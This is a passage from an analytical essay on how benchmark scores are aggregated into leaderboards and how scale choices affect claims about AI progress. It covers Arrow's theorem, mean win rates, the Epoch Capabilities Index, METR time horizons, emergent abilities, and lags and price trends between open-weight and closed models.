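| Pareto | If A beats B on every benchmark, A ranks above B | Alphabetical order |
| Independence | The order of A and B depends only on how each benchmark orders A and B | Borda count, mean win rate, median rank |
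| Non-dictatorship | No single benchmark always settles the order | Ranking by one benchmark |

The proof is short for rules that treat all systems alike and all benchmarks alike. Suppose there are three benchmarks. Independence then requires the rule to settle every two-to-one split between a pair of systems in the same way. If the benchmarks rank the systems ABC, BCA and CAB, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two to one. Ranking the winner of each pair higher gives a cycle, and so does ranking the loser higher, so a two-to-one split must count as a tie. Now suppose the orders are ABC, ABC and BCA. A ties with both B and C, so B and C must also tie. But B beats C on all three benchmarks, so the Pareto condition requires B to rank higher. Arrow's full proof doesn't assume equal treatment.

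Using interval-scale scores instead of rankings does not avoid the problem if each voter's scale can change independently of the others by any positive affine transformation. The economist Amartya Sen showed this in 1970 for rules that receive numerical utilities. *(Im)possibility of Collective Intelligence* (2022), which applies Arrow's theorem to machine learning, contrasts Sen's setting with Arrow's, where the rule receives only rankings.

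With two systems and one benchmark, one positive affine transformation turns scores of 60 and 50 into 1 and 0, and another turns 51 and 50 into 1 and 0, so a ten-point gap is equivalent to a one-point gap. An interval scale adds ratios between gaps to a ranking, such as A's lead over B being twice B's lead over C, but such a ratio needs at least three scores. Under independence, the ranking of two systems can't depend on a third system's scores. Only the order of the two scores can then be used, so Arrow's theorem applies again. It doesn't apply to human-normalised scores, because they always include two fixed anchors, or to geometric means, because they rely on a real zero.

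### Which condition to give up

Nobody wants a leaderboard that could rank A below B when A wins on every benchmark, and ranking by one benchmark makes sense only for people who care about nothing else. In practice, then, leaderboard designers have to give up independence, universality or a complete ranking.

Without independence, the order of two systems can depend on which other systems are included. A leaderboard can limit this by comparing every system with the same fixed panel of older models. New entrants then can't change the order of two existing systems, although choosing a different panel could.

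Gordienko and colleagues would give up universality, on the grounds that real criteria don't produce every possible combination of orders. One pattern that rules out circles is single-peakedness. It holds if the models can be arranged in a line, say from small to large, so that results on each criterion get steadily worse on either side of a single best point. Majority comparison then gives a proper ranking, provided the number of criteria is odd.

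They tested this on MMLU with 83 sets of models and every combination of three to six criteria. Majority comparison gave a ranking without cycles in 93.65% of cases, against 66.64% for random orders. The 93.65% makes the method look better than it is, because most sets had only three to five models and four of the six criteria were versions of accuracy. With one measure of accuracy and two of efficiency, the share was 80.84%. Of 80 datasets from OpenML, a public collection for testing machine-learning methods, only 40 gave a ranking without cycles.

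A designer therefore can't rule out circles, and when one appears, it is best to give up the complete ranking. Gordienko and colleagues suggest checking first whether one system still beats all the others. If none does, they report a shortlist, which is the smallest group whose members all beat every system outside it. On OpenML, 21 of the 40 remaining datasets had an outright winner and 18 of the other 19 gave a shortlist. Most people read a leaderboard to choose a system, and a shortlist is enough for that because they can pick from it by whatever matters most to them.

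### Diversity and stability

Zhang and Hardt measured how easily irrelevant changes can reorder 18 existing leaderboards. Seven of these average scores. For each one, they calculated what would happen if some of the correct answers in each task were replaced by random ones. If a share α of the answers stays intact, an accuracy of s becomes

αs + (1 − α)p,

where p is the accuracy expected on the random part. This is a positive affine transformation, so it keeps the order of the models on every task, and Zhang and Hardt could give each task a different α. In effect, they were testing whether the leaderboard survives independent rescaling of its tasks.

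A computer searched for the values of α that reordered the models most. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, the values it found reversed 54% of pairs among the top 100 models. Even when at least half the answers in every task stayed intact, it could reverse 13% of pairs. On SuperGLUE, an older set of language tasks whose rankings mostly agree, the worst case was 12%.

The other eleven leaderboards use mean win rate, which no rescaling can affect, so Zhang and Hardt changed the entrants instead. They ranked the top fifth of the models on their own, then searched for lower-placed models whose entry would reorder them most. The largest effect they highlight is on a leaderboard that automatically scores the beauty of AI-generated images, where adding such models reversed 40% of the pairs. The top fifth of that leaderboard's 26 models is about five models, which form ten pairs, so about four pairs were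 reversed.

Leaderboards were easier to reorder when their tasks ranked the models more differently. The correlation was 0.96 for leaderboards that average scores and 0.61 for those that use win rates. Some such relationship is unavoidable, because if all tasks rank the models the same way, every sensible rule gives that ranking. Designers can make a leaderboard more stable by choosing similar tasks, but they then learn little more than they would from one task. The reversals are worst cases found by computer search, so they show what could happen to a leaderboard rather than what usually happens.

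### HELM's two rules

Stanford's researchers have used both kinds of rule. Liang, Mai and colleagues (2023), in *HELM Lite*, chose mean win rate because they found averaging different metrics "dubious semantically". They acknowledged that a win rate means nothing on its own and depends on which models take part. But two later leaderboards, HELM Long Context and HELM Arabic, rank models by mean score, according to Stanford CRFM, the research centre that runs them. (HELM entered maintenance mode in June 2026, as Stanford CRFM's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)* announces.)

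HELM Long Context, from September 2025, tests how well models handle very long inputs. It averages five scores of different kinds, including the share of multiple-choice questions answered correctly and a measure of how closely a summary's wording matches a reference. The table shows its top five models by mean score, and the mean win rates calculated from the published scores for all eleven models, counting a tie as half a win.

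| Model | Mean score | Mean win rate | Place by win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.588 | 92% | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.530 | 65% | 5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.527 | 70% | 3 |
| Palmyra X5 | 0.525 | 67% | 4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.519 | 72% | 2 |

GPT-4.1 ranks first by both mean score and win rate, but GPT-4.1 mini and Llama 4 Maverick swap second and fifth place. Scores on the summarization task range only from 0.110 to 0.176, so that task can change a model's mean by at most 0.013, while one of the question-answering tasks can change it by 0.07. Win rates give these two tasks equal influence. They also count tiny differences as whole places. On a task of finding one particular passage in a long conversation, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 0.216, Llama 4 Maverick 0.215 and GPT-4.1 0.214. The task has 100 items, so those gaps could easily be noise.

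Maverick's lead over Gemini 2.0 Flash in win rate also depends on which other models are included. Each does better than the other on two tasks, and they tie on the fifth. Maverick is ahead only because Google's smaller model, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, wrote summaries that scored between theirs. Without Flash Lite, each would win 31 of 45 comparisons.

### Training on the test

Rules also differ in how well they resist cheating. In *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026) calculated how many tasks a developer would have to train each model on a leaderboard on, using the test data, to bring it to the top. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 24 difficult tasks with results for 4,507 models, the median was 22 tasks under mean win rate, 13 under the arithmetic mean, and 12 under either majority comparison or the median score. On MMLU, the median was 44.5 subjects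 under mean win rate and 16 under the arithmetic mean.

Win rates are hard to rig when many models are compared. Suppose the leader beats 95% of its rivals on average, and a middling model beats half of them on every task. Coming first on a task raises the middling model's win rate there from 50% to 100%, so it must come first on 22 of the 24 tasks to overtake the leader. Under majority comparison, 12 first places are enough, because no rival can then beat it on more than half the tasks.

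This is an advantage of mean win rate, but the calculation assumes that the other entrants stay fixed. A developer who can enter extra models can also raise a win rate that way, whereas extra entrants don't affect majority comparison.

### Using gaps where they are justified

Rankings discard the sizes of all gaps between scores, including those that people have good reason to trust. For example, if a company saves the same amount on each customer request a system resolves, a gain of 20 percentage points on a fixed set of requests is worth twice a gain of 10. *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers by Generalized Stochastic Dominance* (2022), by Christoph Jansen and colleagues, offers a way to use such gaps without assuming that the sizes of other gaps are meaningful.

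The method starts from judgments about which results are better than others and, for some pairs of improvements, which improvement is larger. A value function is any assignment of numbers to results that is consistent with all these judgments. One system dominates another if its average value across the benchmarks is at least as high under *every* such function. Without judgments about the size of improvements, this is ordinary stochastic dominance.

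In an invented example, a company tries three systems on two equally large sets of customer requests, and a judge grades each system's tone as good or poor.

| System | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80% resolved, good tone | 50% resolved, good tone |
| B | 60% resolved, good tone | 60% resolved, good tone |
| C | 90% resolved, poor tone | 90% resolved, poor tone |

Ordinary dominance can't rank A against B, because an increasing transformation could make the step from 50% to 60% larger than the step from 60% to 80%. But gaps in resolved requests have a fixed meaning here, so A's 20-point gain on the first set outweighs its 10-point loss on the second, and A dominates B. Neither A nor C dominates the other, because nothing fixes how many resolved requests good tone is worth. The method therefore returns A and C as undominated and leaves the choice to the company.

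This gives up Arrow's requirement of a complete ranking but keeps his independence condition. A new system may dominate A and so remove it from the list, but A still dominates B.

The method applies the same value function to every benchmark, so it assumes that 60% on one is worth as much as 60% on another. That is reasonable for two sets of similar requests, but not for unrelated benchmarks such as a coding test and a history quiz. Analysts can instead treat each benchmark as a separate criterion, as with tone in the example. But a system that is best on any one criterion may then be impossible to dominate, so with dozens of benchmarks almost every system could be undominated.

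## Judging the size and speed of progress

People also use benchmark scores to judge how fast AI is improving and whether progress is speeding up. Suppose the best model solves 10% of a benchmark's tasks one year, 20% the next and 40% the year after. The table shows these results on three scales that all keep them in the same order.

| Scale | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | First rise | Second rise | Progress |
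|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage solved | 10 | 20 | 40 | 10 | 20 | Speeds up |
| Logarithm of the percentage (base 2) | 3.32 | 4.32 | 5.32 | 1 | 1 | Is steady |
| Negative reciprocal of the share solved | −10 | −5 | −2.5 | 5 | 2.5 | Slows down |

The last scale is the natural one for someone who pays for every attempt, even though it looks contrived. A success takes ten attempts on average in the first year, five in the second and two and a half in the third, so the saving per success shrinks each year. Someone with a fixed list of 100 tasks would care about the first scale instead.

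"Progress is accelerating" means that one gap is larger than another, so the claim survives rescaling on an interval scale but not on an ordinal one. As long as each record is higher than the last, we can replace every score with the date a model first reached it. This keeps the scores in order, and the new graph is a straight line because it plots dates against dates. Other increasing transformations can make the same progress appear to speed up or slow down.

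"Exponential" asks for more, because it is a claim about ratios and so needs a scale with a real zero.

### The case for acceleration

The best-known evidence comes from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which infers each model's capability from its scores on many benchmarks. Epoch AI took 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025 and fitted two connected straight lines to the 17 that set a new record, trying 5,000 dates for the break between the lines. In the best fit, the break falls on 8 April 2024, and the record rises by 8.3 points a year before then and 15.5 points a year afterwards.

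Because the index's unit is arbitrary, the ratio between the slopes, 1.85, is a better number to quote than either slope. (METR has estimated a similar ratio, 1.9, for progress since October 2025 on Anthropic's own capability index, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026).)

The estimate is imprecise because it rests on only 17 data points. Epoch AI's 90% ranges are 1.3 to 3.1 for the ratio and March 2023 to August 2024 for the date of the break. The broken line beat a single straight line in 80% to 90% of resampled datasets, depending on how heavily the comparison penalised extra parameters.

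Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) is a later and broader test, covering four metrics: the Capabilities Index, METR's time horizons, an index built from maths problems, and an index built from WeirdML, a benchmark in which models write machine-learning code. For each metric, Epoch AI fitted eight curves to the results before a cut-off date, ranging from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a finite date. It measured how far each curve was from the results of the following six months, then moved the cut-off forward and repeated the test.

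Three of the four metrics showed acceleration. A pair of straight lines did best across them, with one line for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and one for all other models. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the test supports a speed-up but doesn't establish its size or shape.

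A single straight line did best on WeirdML. The benchmark gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers have not aimed their recent training at such conditions. It also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so the analysis might have missed a real break. Epoch AI adds that the other three metrics rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers, so developers can train intensively. The speed-up may not extend to work that is harder to check.

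Epoch AI took logarithms of the time horizons before fitting anything. This matters because a steady doubling counts as acceleration when measured in hours, whereas on a log scale only a shortening of the doubling time does. A series that accelerates in logarithms also accelerates in hours, because converting back stretches high values more than low ones. In general, any transformation that stretches the top of a scale relative to the bottom preserves acceleration, and only one that compresses the top can remove it.

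The acceleration in the Capabilities Index disappears if each point above the April 2024 level represents only 0.54 as much improvement as a point below it, because the two lines then join into one straight line. At the low end of Epoch AI's range, where the ratio is 1.3, a factor of 0.77 would be enough.

### Stretched and squashed scales

Lizka Vaintrob (2026) argues in *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* that most benchmarks distort progress in this way, and that nobody knows the distortion well enough to undo it. Designers choose which tasks to include, and a cluster of tasks at one level of difficulty stretches that part of the scale. For example, if a benchmark has 10 easy problems, 70 medium ones and 20 hard ones, and models master one level a year, the score goes from 10 to 80 to 100, which looks like a leap followed by a slowdown.

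Vaintrob's example is FrontierMath, a set of 300 difficult mathematics problems. A jump of 20 percentage points means 60 more solved problems. A new training method may have made the model much better at mathematics, or the 60 problems may be similar and all need one skill the model had lacked. The score is the same either way, so people have to look at which problems the model solved.

Vaintrob doubts that combining many benchmarks would average out the distortions, because benchmark designers face similar pressures, such as the need to tell the current leading models apart. Twenty benchmarks that show the same trend may therefore provide about as much evidence as three independent ones.

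Gregory Lewis developed this objection in August 2026 with the Capabilities Index in mind. Newer benchmarks discriminate more sharply, so a small gain in capability produces a large gain in score. Suppose models improve by the same amount every year, but benchmark designers switch to tests with slopes twice as steep. The logarithm of the odds of success then rises twice as fast, and raw scores seem to accelerate.

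The index adjusts for this by estimating a slope for each benchmark, but the adjustment works only if every benchmark's curve is a shifted and stretched version of the same curve. Lewis finds that hard to believe of tests as different as chess puzzles and science questions. If the curves can differ in shape, the results determine only the order of the models.

Lewis also points out that the mix of benchmarks changed in 2024. Many of the new ones tested mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, just as developers began to train models for those skills. The index may have shifted towards the new models' strengths, which would make progress appear faster. WeirdML, which showed no acceleration, is a single benchmark, so it could not have been affected by a change in the mix.

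As evidence, Lewis calculates that benchmarks released since 2024 have slopes about 1.5 times as steep, on average, as older ones. This is consistent with the explanation, but steeper slopes alone don't reduce the acceleration. If we respaced the index so that old and new benchmarks had equal slopes, as the Rasch model requires, each point near the top would count for about 1.5 times as much, and the ratio between the two rates of progress would grow from 1.85 to about 2.8.

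The changing mix of benchmarks is the more serious worry. Researchers could test it by refitting the index using only benchmarks older than the models they score. Lewis expects the speed-up to shrink only mildly in this test, and to remain under a different link function as well. The test would be fairly weak, though, because the newest models get nearly everything right on many older benchmarks.

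Epoch AI's reading that progress sped up has a good deal in its favour. If the pace had been steady, the index would have to exaggerate recent gains by a factor of nearly two, starting at about the time developers changed how they train models. According to the statistical model, the best AI model's odds of success on a benchmark with a slope of 1 grew about 1.4-fold a year before the break and 1.9-fold a year after it. The evidence best supports a speed-up in success at the kinds of task that benchmarks contain, above all coding and mathematics. Whether "capability" sped up by the same factor depends on how much capability separates one index score from the next, which nobody has established.

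### METR's time horizons

Vaintrob is less concerned about benchmarks with natural units, and gives METR's time horizons as the main example. METR measures models in hours of human work because hours have a real zero and are a unit everyone understands. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task it is expected to complete half the time, where length is how long the task takes a human rather than the model.

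METR first pays skilled professionals to attempt each task and takes the geometric mean of their successful times, or an expert's estimate where it lacks good timings. It then has the model attempt each task several times and fits the curve

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t),

where p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person t minutes, α reflects the model's ability and β says how fast success falls off as tasks get longer. Setting p to one half makes the left side zero, so the 50% horizon is 2^(α/β) minutes.

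Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of two hours, and each doubling of task length halves its odds of success. Its odds are 1 to 1 on two-hour tasks, 1 to 2 on four-hour tasks (a 33% chance) and 4 to 1 on half-hour tasks (80%), so its 80% horizon is 30 minutes. A 50% horizon describes average success across tasks of that length, and the chance of success on individual tasks can be very different. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, and among tasks of roughly that length it always solved a third, always failed a third and had mixed results on the rest.

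Horizons have grown very fast. In March 2025, METR first estimated that they had doubled about every seven months since 2019, a 3.3-fold increase each year. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months in November, a tenfold increase each year, and the longest horizons of public models at 27 hours. The two doubling times come from different sets of tasks, and METR (2026) had already found the trend "somewhat sensitive to task composition" when it enlarged the set in January.

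"The horizon doubles every 3.6 months" and "the horizon is growing exponentially" both survive rescaling, because changing minutes to hours divides every horizon by 60. For the same reason, an error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor doesn't affect the doubling time. If METR had timed people who worked twice as fast, for example, every horizon would halve. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change all horizons in METR's data by a factor of 2.3, but no variation of the analysis changed the doubling time by as much as 10%.

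An error that grows with task length would distort the trend more. ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR had given the harder tasks to stronger people, who would finish them sooner and make them look shorter than they are. If correcting for this raised every time to the power of 1.25, a tenfold difference between tasks would become an 18-fold one. Growth would still be exponential, but the doubling time would fall from 3.6 months to 2.9. A correction in the other direction would lengthen it. The claim that growth is exponential is therefore more reliable than the estimated doubling time.

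### "Twice as good"

News reports often turn a claim about horizons into one about ability. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) says AI is getting "twice as good" roughly every seven months. A horizon that doubles every seven months implies this only if ability is proportional to the horizon. If ability grew as the square root of the horizon, it would double every 14 months. If it grew as the logarithm, it would rise by the same amount every seven months.

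Lewis shows that the proportional reading has an odd result, which is that one routine update would outweigh all earlier progress in AI. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes, and its successor Opus 4.6 had one of 719. The increase of 426 minutes is larger than the whole distance from zero to Opus 4.5. Counted in doublings, Opus 4.6 gained 1.3 over Opus 4.5, while Opus 4.5 gained about 13 over GPT-2, whose horizon was two or three seconds. Few people would say that the update mattered more than all the progress from GPT-2 to Opus 4.5, so most of us seem to think of ability in something closer to doublings.

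Lewis suggests that the exponential growth in time horizons may come from how long people take on harder tasks, not from how AI improves. Human working time tends to multiply as tasks get harder, and a less able person takes some multiple of an expert's time. If a model's ability rises steadily, the human times of the tasks it can do will then grow exponentially. Lewis partly accepts the reply that employers pay for work by the hour, so a model with twice the horizon might be worth roughly twice as much even if it isn't twice as clever. But METR warns against reading an eight-hour horizon as the ability to do a day's work in an ordinary job, because its tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, and the people it times start with little knowledge of the project.

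### Equal multiples and equal steps

Even people who count progress in doublings assume that each doubling is equally hard to achieve. METR's formula builds this in by making difficulty rise linearly with log₂(t), where t is the time a task takes a human. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested the assumption on METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They replaced log₂(t) with f(log₂(t)), where f is a smooth curve that never falls and is fitted to the data.

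The curve was close to straight over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Tasks of 20 minutes were hardly any harder for AI than tasks of 3 minutes. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

The same growth in a model's time horizon can require very different increases in its odds of success. Suppose a model solves 50% of 4-minute tasks and 47% of 16-minute tasks, so its horizon is 4 minutes. Multiplying its odds of success by 1.13 would raise it to 50% on the 16-minute tasks and quadruple its horizon. Where each doubling of task length halves the odds, quadrupling the horizon requires multiplying the odds by 4.

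The flat stretch is probably real. Nguyen and Fithian fitted their curve to some families of tasks, and it predicted results on other families better than the straight line did on all twelve accuracy measures they tried. Most of the improvement came from systems with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, as expected if the flat stretch is the reason. For most individual systems, however, the improvement was too small to distinguish from noise.

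Today's best models have horizons far beyond 30 minutes, so the flat stretch no longer affects comparisons between them. But nobody knows the shape of the curve for much longer tasks. If the curve is flat again between, say, 30 and 300 hours, a modest improvement could greatly lengthen horizons. If it is steep there, horizons could seem to stall.

Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth on METR's chart, and one of their results helps explain it. Their model estimates an ability as well as a horizon for each system, on the same kind of scale as the Rasch model. After a change of zero and unit, these abilities match the logarithms of METR's horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), and more closely than the corrected horizons do. METR's chart may be a better record of ability than of time. If so, "horizons are growing exponentially" and "ability is growing steadily" describe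 the same results.

Lewis finds much the same with plain scores. Each doubling of the horizon corresponds to about six more percentage points on METR's tasks, so a graph of the share of tasks solved looks like METR's graph with a logarithmic axis. The researchers have only chosen different axes, but readers who see a steepening curve in one chart and a gentle line in another may think they disagree about the facts.

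### Emergent abilities

An earlier debate about sudden progress raised the same question. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. In their graphs, scores on some tasks, such as multi-digit arithmetic, stayed near zero as models grew and then climbed steeply. If abilities really appear without warning, developers can't foresee which abilities their next model will have.

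Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the jumps came largely from the choice of metric. Suppose an answer has ten tokens, and a model gets each one right independently with the same probability. An exact-match score gives credit only if all ten are right.

| Chance of getting each token right | Wrong tokens per answer, on average | Answers with all ten right |
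|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 60% | 4 | 0.6% |
| 70% | 3 | 2.8% |
| 80% | 2 | 10.7% |
| 90% | 1 | 34.9% |

The last column is the first raised to the tenth power. This transformation is increasing, so both columns put the models in the same order, but the first rises evenly while the last seems to jump at the end. Schaeffer and colleagues found that two all-or-nothing metrics accounted for more than 92% of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks. When they scored GPT-3 models' arithmetic by the number of wrong digits instead, the jumps disappeared and the models improved smoothly. Small test sets also produced some of the zeros, because a model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts will usually score zero on a hundred questions.

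This shows that the sharpness of a jump depends on the scale, but it doesn't make the smooth scale the right one. Wei answered that people who ask for a sum want the correct total and get little from one with most of its digits right. The last column is the useful one for them, and it shows an abrupt change.

In a later paper, *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Zhengxiao Du and colleagues (2024) compared models by their training loss, which is lower when a model predicts its training text better. On several benchmarks, performance stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell below a certain value, then began to improve. The pattern remained when they used smooth metrics that take account of the probability a model gives to the right answer.

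Their finding that larger models improve and smaller ones don't is stronger evidence than a steep curve. Unlike the claim that the ability appears suddenly, it can survive rescaling, because no increasing transformation can turn a flat line into a rising one. Noise can obscure a slow improvement, so people can dispute whether the line is truly flat, but they can settle that by testing more items or using a more sensitive metric.

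The choice of horizontal axis can also make a curve steep. Researchers usually plot scores against the logarithm of a model's size or computing power. Suppose a score rises by one point for each unit of computing power. On a logarithmic axis, the step from 1 unit to 10 adds 9 points, and the equally wide step from 10 to 100 adds 90.

### What order alone can show

The order of scores alone supports many claims about progress. On the Capabilities Index, OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, scored higher than every model released before 2025. In Epoch AI's data, no model beat GPT-4's score for more than eleven months after GPT-4's release in March 2023. Both claims hold under any increasing transformation of the index, and the second shows that order is enough to detect a stall. Such a transformation also preserves the date on which a model first reaches a given level, and therefore the time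 between two such dates.

A forecast that the best model will score above 160 by a certain date also survives rescaling if the threshold is converted to the new scale, because people can check it without knowing how far apart 150 and 160 are. Choosing between forecasting methods is harder, because the comparison can depend on those distances. Epoch AI compared its eight curves by their average absolute error in index points, and changing the spacing of the index would change those errors.

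Vaintrob recommends following specific milestones and comparing sample outputs from old and new models. This gives readers a sense of the size of an improvement without assigning it a number, but they must judge for themselves whether this year's improvement was larger than last year's.

The number of new records in a period depends on the order of the scores, so it stays the same on every scale. Epoch AI's data contain one new record between April 2023 and March 2024, and six between April and November 2025. But the count is an unreliable measure of speed because it also depends on how often companies release models. A company that spreads its improvements over ten releases sets ten records instead of the one it would set by releasing them all together.

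## Comparing systems at equal performance

Rescaling doesn't change the date on which a model first reaches a given score, so people can compare two groups of models by how much later one group reaches it. They can also compare how much money or computing it takes to reach that score. Neither comparison requires measuring the size of a gap between scores.

The proof takes two lines. Let x be the chosen score, s any system's score and f any increasing transformation. Then

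s ≥ x exactly when f(s) ≥ f(x),

so the same systems reach the chosen level before and after rescaling, and the earliest date, lowest price and smallest amount of computing among them stay the same too. Time lags, prices and numbers of operations all have real zeros, so "93 days later" and "a tenth of the price" are both meaningful.

### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days between a publicly available closed model first matching or beating each open-weight model's score and that open-weight model's weights becoming public. The scores come from Artificial Analysis's Progress Index, which keeps a common scale over time. The best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337 and came out on 4 November, 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo,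 scored 323 and was 175 days behind at release.

The leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scores 368, and Kimi scores 8% lower. Squaring every score would widen that gap to 16%, but Kimi's 64-day lag would stay the same.

By 3 December, Raschka's figure for Kimi had risen to 93 days, although no score had changed. The lag at release is fixed, while the current lag grows by one day each day until a better open-weight model appears. Both lags survive rescaling, but neither can be used as a forecast. Kimi's 93 days are the time since closed models first reached 337, and open-weight models may need more or less time than that to reach 368.

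Lags also vary with the kind of task. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, covers two kinds of hacking test. On 70 narrow tasks, the open-weight GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which came out four months before it. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse in that attack than a closed model seven months older, so the test gives only a minimum for its lag. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that lag for GLM-5.3 on Epoch AI's index of cyber capability.

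A lag in months can also come from a calculation that depends on the scale. Ho and colleagues found that the top ten models were within about 0.2 units of one another on their capability scale, and that the best score was rising by 0.55 units a year. They concluded that the leading developers were probably a few months apart. Dividing 0.2 by 0.55 gives about four months. Changing the scale's zero or unit wouldn't affect this result, but stretching the top of the scale would increase it, because the recent gap would grow proportionally more than the average yearly rise.

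### The price of a given score

In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) looked for the cheapest way to reach given scores on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games. In January 2025, OpenAI released o3-mini, which could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science, for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for $0.0004 a question, a 725-fold drop in price.

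Points per dollar, a common alternative, still depends on the scale of the score. If system A scores 40 for $1 and system B scores 60 for $2, A gets 40 points per dollar and B gets 30. If we square the scores, A gets 1,600 and B gets 1,800, so the ranking reverses.

Across all the benchmarks and scores, Roodman and Bye found that prices fell about 13-fold a year. The GPQA example is far from typical, with prices falling more than 80-fold a year. Prices fall fastest just after a model first reaches a score, by 75-fold a year at first and by 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new level of performance before competitors catch up.

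Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) estimate in *The Price of Progress* that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls five- to tenfold a year for leading models. Epoch AI had earlier found declines of 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and the score. These estimates can all be correct because each covers different scores and dates.

They can also differ in the unit being priced. Epoch AI's earlier figures are prices per token, while Roodman and Bye's example is a price per question. A model that costs a tenth as much per token but uses 20 times as many tokens costs twice as much per question. For most users, the price per finished task is more useful.

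AISI compared costs only on tasks that both models always solved. Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. In another pair, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. Both models in a pair perform equally on every task included, so the comparison doesn't depend on total scores. But it leaves out every task that only one of them can solve, and people may be willing to pay more for those.

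### Compute-equivalent gains

Researchers can measure a better training method in the same way. Its compute-equivalent gain is how many times more computing developers would need to reach the same score without it. For example, *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI, found that by 2019 developers could match the 2012 accuracy of AlexNet, an image classifier, with 44 times less computing.

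*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) estimates that the computing a language model needs to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months. Ho and colleagues later used their capability scale and found a faster but broadly consistent rate. A fixed amount of computing therefore yields more capability each year, which complicates laws that set thresholds in numbers of computing operations.

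A method's gain may depend on the score at which people measure it. Here is an invented case:

| Score | Computing with the old method | Computing with the new method | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 units | 50 units | 2-fold |
| 60% | 1,000 units | 200 units | 5-fold |
| 70% | 10,000 units | 1,000 units | 10-fold |

Every row survives rescaling, but the claim "the new method is worth five times the computing" is true only at 60%. A developer who tests a method only on small models could badly underestimate its value for large ones.

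### Averages, ceilings and noise

People usually want one number for the lag or the gain, but averaging over scores makes the result depend on the scale again. Suppose open-weight models take 2 months to match closed ones at every score from 0 to 50, and 10 months from 50 to 100. The average lag, weighting all parts of the scale equally, is 6 months. If we square the scores, the scale runs from 0 to 10,000 and the old lower half takes up only a quarter of it, so the average becomes 8 months.

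Averaging over a fixed list of models avoids this, but then the result depends on the list. *How far behind is open-source AI?* reports lags on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index ranging from 2.2 months to 9.8 months, the longest being for DeepSeek V3 in December 2024. DeepSeek-R1 followed within a month, and Raschka puts its lag at only 130 days, though on a different index, the Progress Index.

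The trend in the lag can also depend on the choice of benchmarks. In *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, Dborin (2026) fitted a line to the shrinking lag on the Intelligence Index, and the line reached zero on the date in the title. Raschka's lag on that date was 93 days. Dborin didn't take the extrapolation very seriously, because the average lag over 18 separate benchmarks had stayed at just under five months.

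A benchmark is not useful for comparing models that score near its maximum. If two models both answer everything correctly, one may still be far more capable. Likewise, two weak models may both score zero even if one is slightly better. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, therefore compares open and closed models era by era, and judges Llama 2 70B, from 2023, on benchmarks current at the time.

Noise in a score can change the measured lag a lot, because closed models improve in jumps. In Epoch AI's data from spring 2026, the open-weight Kimi K2.6 scored 151.60 on the Capabilities Index. In a comparison with just two closed models, GPT-5 (150.00) and Gemini 3 Pro (153.45), only Gemini 3 Pro scored at least as high, and it came out five months before Kimi K2.6. If Kimi K2.6 had scored 1.6 points lower, GPT-5 would have matched it too, and the lag would have been more than eight months. Epoch AI's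 uncertainty range for Kimi K2.6, 148.44 to 159.28, includes both scores. Errors that raise or lower all the models' scores together wouldn't affect the lag, so the range probably overstates the uncertainty in the lag, but one model's lag is still much less certain than a figure in days implies.

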